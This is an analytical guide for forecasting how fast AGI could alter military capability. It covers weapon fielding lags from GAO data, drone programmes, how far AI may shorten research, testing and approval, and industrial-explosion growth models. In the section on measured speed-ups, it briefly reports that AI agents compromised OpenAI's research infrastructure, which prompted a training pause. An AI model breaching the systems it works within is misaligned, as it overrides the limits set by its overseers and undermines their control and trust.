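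The gaps could be shorter for AGI than they were for ChatGPT, because the secure networks, contracts and user accounts will already exist. If AGI does the same tasks better, such as writing intelligence summaries, units that have reorganised around weaker AI may be able to switch to it almost as easily as they install an update. But if AGI could plan a whole campaign, the armed forces would first have to decide whether to let it, and much of their experience with chatbots wouldn't help.

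## Estimate how long new weapons take to field in numbers

A military can install a better AI model on thousands of computers in an afternoon, but to field a better torpedo it has to design one, test it and build thousands of copies. In recent programmes, this kind of work has taken from a few months for small drones to about 17 years for a large transport aircraft. None of these programmes had anything like AGI to help with design and testing, so they give a baseline for how long the hardware routes take today.

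### What the 12-year average measures

The best American figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the costliest weapon programmes, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The average time to deliver a capability has risen to just over 12 years.

That average describes the 75 largest established programmes, not all 104. GAO measures from a programme's official start to its initial operational capability, which usually means some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that had reached this point took 11 years on average. Another 17 had not reached it but had a public date for doing so, and were expected to take nearly twelve and a half years. The remaining 15 had no date or a secret one.

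The true average is probably worse. Six programmes have dropped their old dates, mostly after long delays, and haven't set new ones, so the average excludes them. Eight others postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without changing the date they expect to have a usable weapon. Some programmes never deliver one. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a ground control system for GPS satellites that the Space Force abandoned in April 2026, after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

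For a forecaster, GAO's measurement also starts too late and ends too early. It leaves out the time needed to think of a weapon and find the money before a programme starts. *Move Fast and Scale*, by former deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, puts the Pentagon's normal cycle of planning, budgeting and appropriation at two years. In 2018 Mike Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that the United States took 16 years on average to turn an idea into an operational capability. The years before the official start may explain much of the difference between his figure and GAO's.

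A few working units rarely shift the military balance. Suppose a navy declares initial capability with six submarine-hunting drones but needs 60 to cover the ocean. If its shipyard builds 12 a year, the navy will wait another four and a half years for the full fleet. Even a large stock may not help if the weapon is poor. The US Army has nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets from a programme that began in 2018, but they don't meet soldiers' needs, so most will go into storage.

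The average is also a poor guide to cheap weapons, because it covers only major programmes. A programme normally counts as major only if the Pentagon expects to spend more than $1 billion on developing the weapon or $4.5 billion on buying it. Aircraft carriers and nuclear missiles qualify, but a $5,000 drone would reach the purchase threshold only if the Pentagon planned to buy more than 900,000 of them.

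### The five-year pathway

The Pentagon has a faster route for weapons it thinks it can prototype or field within five years, and 23 of the 104 programmes are using it. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they entered, which for GAO generally means nobody had yet shown a prototype working in realistic conditions. Many of these programmes have struggled to finish on time.

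The F-15EX, an updated version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, entered the pathway with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. The programme to put new engines on the B-52 bomber also began on the pathway, but it is now expected to take 14 years in total to provide an initial capability. Both programmes updated designs that had been flying for decades, so a forecaster can't assume that upgrading an old weapon will be quick.

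Hicks and Sherman give an older example of fast fielding. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought tens of thousands of vehicles built to survive mines and roadside bombs. It used proven technology, set few requirements, and ran production, testing and fielding at the same time. Casualties among troops in these vehicles were about 75% lower than among troops in Humvees. A former manager of the programme doubted that other programmes could repeat this, because few have constant support from senior leaders and an almost unlimited budget.

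An AGI could get weapons through these stages faster by designing them with only proven parts. But any advantage would then have to come from combining those parts in new ways. If the advantage depended on a new sensor or engine, engineers would first have to make that part work outside the laboratory.

The invented figure of eight years for the submarine-hunting drone in the earlier examples looks optimistic. The US Navy began its Orca programme for a large uncrewed submarine in 2017, and the first prototype arrived in September 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The Navy expects the remaining four prototypes in January 2027, which would give it five almost ten years after the programme began.

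### Small drones in Ukraine and the United States

Hicks and Sherman recall that Ukraine, Russia and Iran had only begun to scale up production of cheap drones in the summer of 2023. Three years later, Ukraine and Russia were building many millions a year. Much of this growth was in first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera and usually crashes into the target. Their makers started in workshops rather than factories and could buy cheap Chinese parts in bulk. Small drones are also quick to redesign, which helps when the enemy soon adapts to each new model.

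Replicator was the Pentagon's first big attempt to buy cheap drones at something like this speed. Hicks announced it on 28 August 2023 and promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials normally take one to two years to agree on what commanders need and choose weapons to meet that need, because each office waits for the previous one to finish. Replicator's staff instead put the offices on a secure call together and got Hicks's approval for the first group of weapons before Christmas. They chose designs that were close to ready, including the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles until its operator finds a target.

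*DOD Replicator Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites a former official who said the armed forces had received only hundreds of autonomous systems by the August 2025 deadline. Aviation Today (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator, still considered it a success because thousands more were on contract and coming off the assembly line. The new procedure had saved at least eight months, but production then delayed the programme.

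Drone Dominance, the Trump administration's successor effort, buys simpler drones. Companies compete for orders by having military operators fly their drones. In March 2026, after the first round, DefenseScoop (2026) reported a plan to buy 30,000 attack drones for about $150 million, with delivery within five months.

Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that by 25 August the 11 companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the official order tracker. They were supposed to deliver half within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Only three had finished, and the military had not yet formally accepted any drones from one of those three. Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts from outside China, which US law requires the companies to use.

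Even so, getting more than 13,000 drones in under six months is extremely fast compared with the programmes GAO assesses. The drones also improved quickly. In the first round, only 24% of them flew 10 km. In the second, about six months later, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 km, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Some of the improvement may have come from new companies entering rather than from upgrades to the same drones.

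The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones after the second round. Owen West, who runs its Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate that the aim was to purchase more than 200,000 by January 2028. Deliveries up to late August averaged about 2,400 a month. They would have to average about 11,700 a month from September 2026, nearly five times as many, for 200,000 drones to arrive by the start of 2028. Because West's target is for purchases, the Pentagon could meet it by placing the orders and still have far fewer drones in its units.

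Totals can also mislead by combining different kinds of systems. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports a year's deliveries to American forces in the Middle East. More than 24,000 of the items were defences against drones, while only about 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were sea drones.

Whether 200,000 small drones are enough depends on the outcome the forecaster chose. They could matter a great deal along a land front. But the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a drone with a range of 15 km would have to be launched from a ship or larger aircraft near the island, or by troops already on it. The forecaster would have to add the time needed to field those.

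### Is China faster?

Some American officials have said that China develops weapons much faster than the United States. According to Acquisition Talk's *China iterates twice as fast through military development and fielding cycles* (2021), Griffin compared his 16 years for the United States with fewer than seven for China. In 2022 a senior US Air Force official said that China was getting new equipment "five to six times" faster, according to The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official*.

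By contrast, Curriden (2023), in *The Chinese Acquisition Process*, told Congress's US-China commission that large Chinese programmes generally take 10 to 15 years, much like American ones. The Y-20 transport aircraft took about 17 years to reach something like initial capability, and the J-15 carrier fighter took 11 to 13 although it was a very high priority. When China rushed the early stages, it usually had to spend longer on engineering later and built few copies at first. Curriden thought the DF-17 hypersonic missile may have been quicker but was not sure.

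I find Curriden's estimate more convincing because it rests on named programmes with dates. The officials also had a reason to stress Chinese speed, since they wanted the Pentagon to reform. But Curriden worked from public sources, which often don't show when a secret programme began, and concluded that they aren't enough to tell which country is faster. The testimony covers only large weapons, and upgrades, software and sensors may be fielded faster.

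The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) lists stealth fighters, hypersonic weapons, lasers and electromagnetic catapults for aircraft carriers that China introduced within a decade. Each may have taken longer than that to develop, because a country that starts many 12-year programmes at about the same time will later introduce many weapons at about the same time. A forecaster should probably use similar development times for large Chinese and US weapons, with a wider range for China.

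The evidence for a Chinese advantage is stronger in production. Chinese companies dominate the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts, and China can build factories much faster than most Western countries.

### How quickly factories can expand

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined how fast the world could increase robot production if robots suddenly became much more useful. They began with estimates for 2025.

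| Type | Output in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of these machines have no military use as they are. The wheeled robots are mostly vacuum cleaners, and most of the humanoids go to research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work. The six-month doubling time for humanoids is a poor guide to future growth, since doubling an output of a few thousand is much easier than doubling one of a million.

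A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to open, but could take six to nine with unlimited funding. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started. In most Western countries a new factory takes at least two years. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months, so an American mobilisation would probably start with conversions.

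The supply of parts also limits production. Denain and Rivière found that the tightest constraint on humanoids is precision gearboxes, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million a year of one important type, and the humanoid in their calculation needs six. If all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. This cap would rise as suppliers expanded, but robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes each.

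Denain and Rivière also looked at how fast output grew when governments badly needed more of something. If output is multiplied by g each year, the time it takes to multiply output by N is:

years = log N / log g

The last column below applies this formula to a twentyfold increase.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Years to multiply output by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 1.9 |
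| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 2.0 |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.9 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 4.6 |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | About ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 5.6 |

If these cases are a fair guide, a country could go from making 1,000 of a weapon a year to 20,000 in two to six years. The wartime governments could turn car factories over to tanks and aircraft, but a modern stealth fighter would be much harder for a car factory to build. The artillery shells are the most recent case and the slowest, even though shells are simple to make. But the United States and Europe were not fighting the war themselves, and would presumably have tried harder if they had been.

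The study has a similar row for drones, in which yearly growth rises only from ×1.11 to ×1.32. These figures can't describe Ukraine's output, which went from workshop production to millions of drones within a few years. They probably reflect the global drone industry, much of which makes civilian drones.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They consider 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable. They assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building more robots. Their figures don't cover explosives, warheads or military sensors, any of which could delay a weapon after its motors and frame were ready.

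### Lags by type of weapon

These ranges cover the time from the decision to buy a weapon until trained units have it in useful numbers. They are judgements based on the cases above, and they assume peacetime and no large speed-up from AI. A war could shorten most of them.

| Weapon | Years | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones made from parts already on sale | 0.5–2 | Drone Dominance delivered 13,440 in under six months, but behind schedule |
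| Larger drones with nearly finished designs | 2–4 | Replicator had delivered only hundreds after two years |
| Major upgrades of existing aircraft | 5–15 | The F-15EX reached full-rate production within five years; the B-52's engines will take 14 to reach an initial capability |
| New large uncrewed aircraft and submarines | 6–14 | The first Orca prototype took eight years |
| New crewed aircraft, warships and large missiles | 12–20 | Initial capability takes 11 to 12 years in the United States and 10 to 15 in China, and production in numbers takes longer |
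| General-purpose robots, once they can do the work | 2–4 | A new factory takes from six months to over two years, and then needs enough parts |

A weapon based on new science would also need research time, for which there is no good average. The forecaster also has to add any delay between the AI milestone and the decision to buy. If an armed force needed a normal two-year budget cycle to start buying small drones, getting the money could take longer than getting the drones.

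Weapons already in development when the milestone arrives may benefit from it much sooner. In *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, Novelly (2026) reports that two companies will build uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters, while six others compete to develop the jets' autonomy software. If much better AI appeared after the jets were in service, the Air Force could try to install it without designing a new aircraft.

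The delay to add depends on the route. If the AI milestone arrives in 2030 and a government decides that year to buy everything in the table, small drones would be ready between mid-2030 and 2032 and new warships between 2042 and 2050, by the ranges above. The common mistake is to add GAO's 12-year average to every route, which would put every weapon in 2042. Adding Drone Dominance's few months to every route would be just as wrong, because it would put new warships far too early.

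## Judge how far AI shortens research, testing and approval

A large American weapons programme takes 12 years on average. AGI could shorten that a lot, though nobody has yet used it to develop a major weapon. The reduction depends on how much of that time engineers spend thinking, and how much they spend waiting for steps that better thinking can't speed up.

### The case for a century of progress in a decade

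In their submarine example, Pruet and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up, or a century of military science every decade, as an illustration and not a forecast. But they give a reason to take it seriously, which is that superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and researchers are using AI to look for ones that work at higher temperatures and so would be easier to deploy at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

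Pruet and colleagues concede that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI might slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories, because researchers would then keep those theories longer.

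MacAskill and Moorhouse make a wider version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and try to quantify it. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies keep buying chips and each chip runs more AI of a given quality. They expect AI's research effort to match that of all human researchers within two decades and then keep growing.

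One calculation estimates how much total research effort would have to grow over ten years to produce a century of progress at the current rate. It accounts for two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

| Growth in research effort over ten years | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Needed if thinking were the only input | 600 |
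| Needed after an allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000 |
| Their conservative scenario, fivefold growth a year | About 10 million |
| Their aggressive scenario, 25-fold growth a year | About 100 trillion |

Even the conservative scenario gives about a thousand times more research effort than they think necessary. Their low estimate is ten billion, but growing fivefold each year for ten years gives only about ten million. They conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

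The allowance for experiments is the weakest number in the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse round 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten, which assumes that ten times as much thinking can make up for scarce laboratories and slow tests. They give good reasons why it might help. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful experiments, and find things in old data that people had missed. But testing whether a battery survives a year in seawater takes a year, unless someone finds a quicker test that predicts the result.

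The argument is also about average progress across all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse say we could get a century of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. But a navy needs progress in specific technologies. If a submarine-hunting drone needs a better battery, a century of progress in mathematics won't help much unless some of it leads to that battery.

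### Tests that thinking can't replace

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), who works at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, assumes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all the scientific work one can do on a computer, and then considers what would still slow science down.

One of DeBardeleben's examples is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 materials, and simulations reduce them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make but has enough instrument time to measure only two. If the agents proposed ten million materials instead, the laboratory could still measure only two.

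Better simulations would help, because the two materials would be more likely to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulation to replace many physical experiments in materials science and robotics. DeBardeleben agrees that a good simulation can rule out many candidates, but points out that engineers must compare it with measurements to know where to trust it. Simulation should therefore save the most time on weapons that resemble existing ones, and less on a missile that flies faster and gets hotter than anything engineers have measured.

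Faster design can even waste testing. Boeing flew prototypes of the T-7A training jet for hundreds of hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine in February 2025, the Pentagon's top testing official said the military couldn't use those hours to judge how well the aircraft would do its job, because the design had changed too much. An AI that improved a design every week would cause the same problem more often, unless the design changes were halted.

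Combat data are the hardest to get. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI succeeds partly because it works under favourable institutional conditions, which may not exist in war. A shop can train its AI on millions of purchases made under stable rules, while an army has far fewer battles to learn from and faces an enemy that will change tactics as soon as the AI starts to work.

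### Do institutions set the pace?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known argument that AI will take decades to transform society, however fast AI itself improves. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing it into products and getting organisations to adopt them. They argue that each step can happen only so fast, and that the limits are strictest where mistakes are dangerous.

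Their main example is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing AI, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but developing them took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely put many more on the road until the previous version had proved reliable.

Another example shows why testers don't trust laboratory results. Epic, a health software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a hospital wouldn't know in time for a useful warning. Torpedo guidance software could fail for a similar reason if it learned to recognise the practice target instead of a submarine.

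The AI Futures Project replies that self-driving cars took decades because today's AI needs so much data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need 20 years of practice. This is a good answer to the part of the delay that comes from learning, and it also weakens Lindsay's point about combat data. But an AI that learned faster would still have to be tested and approved.

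Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their argument. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that most of the usual brakes are weaker there. A company suffers for its own failures through lawsuits and lost customers, while an army's failures fall on taxpayers, soldiers and civilians, and secrecy hides many of them. Fear of a rival also gives armed forces a reason to move before they are sure. They can buy weapons through special procedures for urgent needs, and foreign companies can test their weapons at the front in Ukraine. The head of Brave1, the Ukrainian organisation that runs those tests, advertised that companies don't have to wait months for a permit.

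I think Sullivan is right about software and small drones, which armed forces have adopted quickly under pressure. The argument is less convincing for large weapons. The programmes in the 12-year average also had secrecy, taxpayers' money and a rival in China, but were still slow. War would remove more of the delay, but would risk failures like those of the B-29's engines.

Officers also need reasons to trust AI's output. In US Air Force experiments in 2025, teams had about two weeks to write AI planning tools. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that this left no time to build in all the necessary checks, and that a system for real operations would take longer.

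Even when people accept a new technology, organisations may take years to switch to it. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer break widely used encryption. America's standards agency didn't announce a competition to find replacements until 2016. Pruet and colleagues argue that even if good replacements had appeared quickly, organisations would have needed many years to adopt them. Faster mathematics would have shortened only part of the delay between Shor's paper and the adoption of new encryption.

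Budgets have a similar limit, since legislators would still have to agree to the spending, as they did after Replicator's 40 briefings.

### Measured speed-ups

The clearest recent example of AI speeding up weapons testing is in the paperwork. Cloys (2026), in *From weeks to minutes*, describes an AI tool at the US Air Force Test Center that drafts test plans, hazard analyses and reports. One tester used it to write the measures for judging a system in operational use. The task had taken more than 20 hours, but the AI produced a draft in under two hours, after less than five minutes of human input. Another user built a tool that drafts a rough cost estimate in under a minute, a job that had taken several people hours.

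These are two successes that the Air Force chose to publicise, not a controlled study. They measure only first drafts, which engineers still have to review and correct. Flight time doesn't change. If paperwork takes one month of a six-month test campaign, instant paperwork would still leave five months.

The evidence from laboratories is broader. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 estimates of speed-ups from 16 publications. Most are from biology and medicine, but some are from chemistry and materials science.

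| Work | Without the new system | With it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 20 chemical compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 times |
| Heating a material to fuse its powder into a solid | 2–6 hours | 10 minutes | 12–36 times |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | About half a day each | 8 days in total | About 40 times |
| A whole protein-engineering project | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 times |

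The large numbers are for single tasks, and the smallest is for a whole project. The chemistry system was fast mainly because it worked on 16 samples at once and ran around the clock. That advantage should carry over well to a search for better explosives or battery materials, where a laboratory can test many small samples side by side, but badly to warships, since no one will build 16 of them to compare. The protein project lost time to shipping delays. The researchers thought that continuous operation might cut the project to one or two weeks, but that is a projection.

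Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that current AI could roughly double the speed of thinking and physical work in biomedical research. For much more advanced AI, they use speed-ups of 100 times for thinking and 25 times for physical work, based on the best results in special cases. They asked eight senior researchers whether these higher figures were plausible. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought 100 times was too high, and seven of eight thought 25 times was too high for carrying out experiments. But four of seven found a 100-times speed-up plausible for ethics approval.

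One explanation for this result is that approval, which might seem beyond AI's reach, involves little actual work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review of scientific papers took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. Using AI to cut those six hours to minutes would save almost no time if the paper still waited in the same queue. But an organisation that trusted AI to do the first review could eliminate most of the queue. The same may be true of some military approvals, though not of those that depend on a live test.

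AI research has sped up more than most fields. By mid-August 2026, researchers at OpenAI were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The number of experiments per active experimenter had reached a record, though the company also had more computing power. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck.

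Safety concerns also delayed OpenAI's work. In July, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An armed force would presumably be at least as cautious if the agents were designing missiles. OpenAI's figures are a fair guide to how fast military software might improve, but a poor guide to how fast hardware might.

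The fastest progress is in problems that a computer can solve and check. DeBardeleben gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, which asks how large a network can be if each point has a limited number of links and any two points are only a few steps apart. A public table lists the best known answer for 126 versions of the problem. Between January and 7 October 2026, researchers broke 192 records in 80 of them. DeBardeleben notes that older records are incomplete and that the count doesn't prove AI caused the progress. Codebreaking and some kinds of software are similar enough that their research stage could shrink almost as much. Undersea sensing is different because it has to be tested in the ocean.

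### Amdahl's law and a 12-year programme

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that the processors can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same rule, known as Amdahl's law, to AI agents:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work that speeds up, and N is how many times faster that work gets. In the earlier example, four years of a 12-year lag were research, which AI made ten times faster, so p is one third and N is 10. The overall speed-up is 1.43 times, which gives the same 8.4 years as before. If AI made the research instantaneous, the lag would still be eight years.

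When stages follow one another and speed up by different amounts, the forecaster can estimate the total time by dividing the length of each stage by its own speed-up and adding the results.

| Stage | Years today | Speed-up | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 10 times | 0.4 |
| Testing | 3 | 2 times | 1.5 |
| Production set-up | 3 | 1.5 times | 2.0 |
| Approval | 2 | None | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **About 2 times** | **5.9** |

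Testing could go twice as fast even if each flight took as long as before, for example if simulation halved the number of flights. Production set-up means getting the first factory ready. Robots that build more factories could change that figure a great deal, but their effect is a separate question from how fast AI can think.

In this example, AI makes design ten times faster but the whole programme only about twice as fast. Approval took a sixth of the original programme and now takes a third of the new one. Removing approval would save two years and cut the total to 3.9 years, while making design instantaneous would save less than five months. A government that wanted its weapons sooner would therefore gain more from shortening approval than from buying a better AI designer.

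But approval sometimes catches real faults. If the government skipped approval and then spent three years repairing a fault that a review would have found, the programme would take 6.9 years, a year longer than with the review.

A sceptic who thought AI would double the speed of design and change nothing else would get a total of ten years. An enthusiast might assume design becomes 100 times faster, testing five times, production set-up three times and approval four times, and would get just over two years. Because researchers have measured so little outside laboratories and software, a forecaster should use a range nearly this wide for a large weapon. I would put more weight on the middle than on either end, because large speed-ups are well documented for individual tasks but not for whole projects.

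Programmes already under way will gain less than those that start after the milestone, which get the full saving. If the AI arrives when design and testing are finished, it can shorten only the production set-up, from three years to two, so the programme takes 11 years instead of 12.

An armed force might also use AI to start more programmes instead of finishing one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes that Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterpoint to Amdahl's law, describes this choice, since people with more processors often take on bigger jobs. Ten new types of missile could be more useful than one that arrives early. But if all ten need the same test range, each may have to wait longer, and testing could slow down even though every engineer has become more productive.

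### Applying the research speed-up to everything

The common mistake is to apply AI's effect on research to the whole lag. Robbin Laird (2026), a defence analyst, wrote in a commentary on the OpenAI paper that if AI made research and development even five times faster, current weapons programmes would be obsolete before completion. That could happen to a programme whose weakness a rival can exploit with new software. Otherwise the weapon won't be obsolete until the rival has also tested, approved and built whatever makes it so.

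Suppose a government starts the 12-year programme in January 2030 with AI that makes design ten times faster. With the speed-ups in the table, the weapon would be ready near the end of 2035. A forecast that divided the whole 12 years by ten would give early 2031, almost five years too early.

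## Judge how fast automated factories could expand arms production

In the last example, AI sped up the whole 12-year programme, but setting up production still took two years. If robots could build the factory, work in it and make more robots there, set-up could be much quicker and output much larger. Writers on AI use the term "industrial explosion" for rapid growth in physical production that happens because machines build and run more machines without human labour.

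### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how this might unfold in three stages. They present the paper as a rough note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Someone filling artillery shells could wear a phone camera while an AI watched, corrected mistakes and reorganised the line around its slowest step. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three guesses: workers become twice as productive, better management makes companies three times as productive, and the manual workforce doubles as desk workers take manual jobs. The last guess looks too high. A LessWrong reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and that many office workers might prefer benefits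 to a factory job. But even a twofold gain would help an arms maker, and it wouldn't require better robots.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Factories full of different machines would make parts for one another and together could produce everything they consisted of, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, though in their appendix they conclude "a few years". The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Growth should speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the rate doubled after every three, and the first doubling took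 a year, the first three doublings would take three years and the next three only 18 months.

Third-stage machines are far smaller and might eventually build things atom by atom. Small things are quicker to build. Some bacteria populations, for example, double in hours, and fruit fly populations in days. Davidson and Hadshar think physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. Nobody knows how to build such machines yet, so forecasters have no good basis for predicting when a weapon that depends on them will arrive.

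Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than rapid improvement in AI software and to be slower at first. Desk work produces documents and screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. AI algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, but robots perhaps only every one to four years. A company that has trained an AI can run millions of copies at once, but would need years to build millions of robots.

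### Binder's maximum growth rate

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for the second stage. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that no other technology improves, so growth depends on how fast the economy's machines can make more machines.

A toy economy with only machines and steel shows the method. In a year, a machine can either make ten tonnes of steel or build one new machine, which takes ten tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. Building one machine a year takes two machines, one to make the steel and one to do the building. These two lose 0.2 of a machine to wear, which leaves a net gain of 0.8 on a stock of two. The economy can therefore grow by 40% a year and double in about two years, but only if half of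 its machines make steel and half build machines.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum for any number of goods. Every industry must grow at the same rate, g, and for each good:

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

For machines in the toy economy, this gives 1 = 0 + 0.2 + 2g, so g is 0.4, or 40%.

Binder does the same for 402 American industries. The US government publishes tables of the equipment each industry owns and of what it buys from every other industry, such as how much aluminium aircraft makers use. The latest detailed tables are for 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method of analysis in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could return to war production.

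In the technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a 398-industry version of the tables and concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. The series' growth rates give these doubling times. Each row adds a new cost or delay to those in the rows above.

| What the calculation includes | Years to double, plants run as now | Years to double, plants staffed around the clock |
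|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody could staff them, but robots would remove that obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

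In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder estimates that redesigning production for machines, for example by eliminating offices and drivers' cabs, could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. This estimate also assumes that AGI eliminates all regulatory delay. These figures are estimates of what is physically possible. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder shows an industrial explosion could happen but says very little about how likely it is.

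### Why the first doubling is slow

No real economy would start with the best mix of industries. Suppose the toy economy begins with 100 machines, of which 90 make steel and ten build machines. Existing machines can't switch tasks, but each new one goes wherever it helps growth most.

| End of year | Machines building machines | Machines making steel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
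| 1 | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| 2 | 36 | 73 | 109 |
| 3 | 67 | 67 | 134 |
| 4 | 94 | 94 | 188 |

In the first year, the ten new machines only replace the ten that wear out. The economy takes 4.2 years to double and doubles again about two years later.

Binder finds a similar pattern when the model starts from today's American economy. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires, while total output takes several years to double. Electricity output grows more slowly than that of the other key industries because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment. It takes about four years to double and two more to double again. Since everything needs energy, Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

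*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* gives a range of results for electricity.

| Assumptions | Years to double | Years to quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Plants run as now, no construction delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Plants run around the clock, no construction delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, half-year delays, 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Around the clock, one-year delays, 30% of output invested | 6.7 | Over 10 |

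These times start from full automation, which may come well after AGI. They also assume that a planner makes the best investment at every moment. To estimate the production lag after AGI, a forecaster has to add the time until robots can do nearly all physical work and the time until companies invest on a huge scale.

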